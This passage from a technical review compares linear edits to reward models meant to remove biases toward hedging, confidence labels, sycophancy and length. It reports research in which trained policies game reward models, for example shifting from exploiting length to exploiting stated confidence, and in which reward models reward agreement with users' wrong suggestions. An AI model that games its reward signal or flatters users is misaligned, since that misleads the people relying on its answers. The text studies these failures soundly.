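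The edit beat the better of two fine-tuning runs on the targeted flaws in every model, by a reported average of 13.7 points. But the fine-tuning runs used at most 942 pairs, a low learning rate and a frozen reward head, so they are a weak comparison.

Liu and colleagues also split each direction into a part that tracks presentation style and a part at right angles to it. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the rest raised it by 5.3, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the parts interact, but accuracy can show this pattern even when the parts' effects on the reward only add together, as they do in a linear head. Suppose that style and the remaining part each add 1 to a hacked answer's reward, and that everything else favours the good answer by 0.5. The hacked answer then leads by 1.5. It still leads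 by 0.5 if either part is removed alone, so the ranking changes only when both are removed, which puts it 0.5 behind.

### Strengths above 1

Every strength in the table is above 1, the value at which the removed directions would stop affecting the edited head's score. Above 1, their effect is reversed. At 1.25 it is a quarter of its original size, and at 2.50 it is one and a half times its original size. RM-Mistral's edited head therefore penalises these features more strongly than the original head rewarded them.

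The way HARVE chooses its directions helps explain why stronger edits scored better. For each targeted flaw, an edit at strength 1 brings the average margin on the pairs the model originally misranked to exactly zero, so the model probably still misranks many of them. Ranking most of them correctly requires a stronger edit, which raises the average margin above zero.

The benchmark rewards this push because the planted flaw is always in the rejected response. In every hedge-stripping pair, the better answer is the one with more caveats, so a head that always preferred caveats would score perfectly on these pairs. It would also prefer "I think 2+2 is probably 4" to "2+2 equals 4". The benchmark's closest check on excessive caution is a set of pairs in which legal disclaimers replace the answer, but Liu and colleagues don't report results for this set separately after the edit.

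RM-Bench has a similar problem. Before editing, GRM scored 31.8% on RM-Bench's chat questions, so reversing all its rankings would have scored about 68%, which is higher than the edited model's 64.3%. The edit may therefore have reversed the effect of a cue rather than made the model better at judging answers. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench results when choosing the strengths, so the gains are not fully independent evidence.

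An experiment by Fein and colleagues shows how removing directions too strongly can do harm. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, recorded which label each reward model preferred, and correlated that preference with whether the model had picked the correct answer. They then removed the directions for the three labels at different strengths.

| Reward model | No edit | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
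|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At strength 1.5, the correlation almost disappeared in all four recent models, probably because an automatic preference for one label had become an automatic preference for another. Neither preference depends on whether the answer is correct. Even strength 1 was too high for the two Llama-based models, whose preferences had reflected some real knowledge. HARVE's lowest strength is 1.10, and its benchmark doesn't measure this kind of damage.

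### Can a linear edit correct sycophancy?

Fein and colleagues found that a linear edit doesn't correct sycophancy. In *HARVE*, however, accuracy on the category called sycophantic hacking rose from an average of 77% to 90%. The results are compatible because the two studies tested different things.

Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is Sydney." They counted how often the reward model switched to a wrong suggestion on questions it otherwise got right. This rate ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen 8B to 63% for DeBERTa. They also counted how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the model otherwise got wrong.

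Removing the agreement direction often reduced harmful agreement, but usually reduced helpful agreement more. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen 8B's harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while its helpful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama on maths questions, harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. A reward model that ignored the user's suggestion would score zero on both measures. To do well on both, it must give weight to the suggestion only when its own judgement is unreliable, and removing one direction can't make the weight depend on that. The AllenAI result fails even the simpler standard of ignoring the user, because the model followed wrong suggestions more often.

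*HARVE* defines sycophantic hacking to include answers that bend their reasoning towards the user's preferred outcome, answers that replace substance with disclaimers, and answers that omit necessary caveats. The edit targeted missing caveats in all eight models, but bent reasoning in only two. Five of the other six already had accuracies of at least 90% on bent reasoning. Much of the 13-point gain may therefore come from correcting a bias against hedging, which Fein and colleagues also found easy to correct. None of the pairs tests whether the model still rewards answers that accept a user's correct suggestion.

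In an earlier study, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a third definition of sycophancy, feedback that follows the user's opinion. They asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems and varied whether the user claimed to like or dislike each one. They then trained a linear probe for sycophancy on a reward model's activations and subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward model's score. In best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses, feedback selected by the original score followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew, while feedback selected by the adjusted score followed it less closely. Whether someone likes a poem is poor evidence of its quality, so the penalty had little helpful agreement to remove in this test. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on general performance for later work.

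The three studies suggest that a linear edit can reduce agreement, flattery or overconfidence when less of it is always better, but none shows that such an edit can make a reward model agree only when the user is right.

### Cues that merge before the last layer

Suppose an intermediate layer represents an answer's correctness and its confident tone in separate coordinates, $a$ and $c$, and later layers write only the sum $a + c$ into the final hidden state. The head can change the weight of this sum, but it can't lower the weight of tone without also lowering the weight of correctness. Two responses with the same sum get the same score from any head, even a nonlinear one.

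Two cues, such as correctness and tone, can also have directions that partly overlap. Removing the tone direction then also removes the part of correctness that lies along it. This loss matters little when other directions carry the same information, as they seem to for hedging.

A developer could instead edit an earlier layer, where the two coordinates are still separate. No change to $w_r$ could have the same effect, but the later layers might respond to the edit in unexpected ways or rebuild the cue from other information. Retraining could teach the network to keep the coordinates separate, but this would require preference pairs in which tone and correctness favor opposite responses.

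### Effects on a trained policy

Neither Fein and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a policy with an edited reward model. Best-of-64 sampling comes closest, but it only selects among responses from an unchanged policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which may then learn other ways to raise its score.

Lamparth and colleagues, whose team includes three researchers from the bias study, observed this with a simpler correction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model with Skywork-Llama 8B as the reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response. They did four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

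| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC for telling right from wrong answers by stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and without the penalty, training left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. This is plausible for Skywork-Llama, which originally lost 27 points of accuracy when a correct answer was hedged. Dropping a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" would save tokens and raise the score. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so much of the harm may have come from too strong a penalty. The experiment also did not remove a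 bias direction, so it shows a risk for such edits but does not measure their effect.

No score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another cue or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every response is known. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the benchmark stay the same, and only the starting policy changes. Different starting policies write different responses, so the same correction can help one policy and harm another. The paper with this proof also surveys 30 published methods, none of which has enough reported evidence to rule out either failure.

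They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies from different model families, and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses as well as their correctness. Nadaf leaves the same question open for edits to the reward head. A reward model that no longer favours verbosity in a direct test might still produce a verbose policy.
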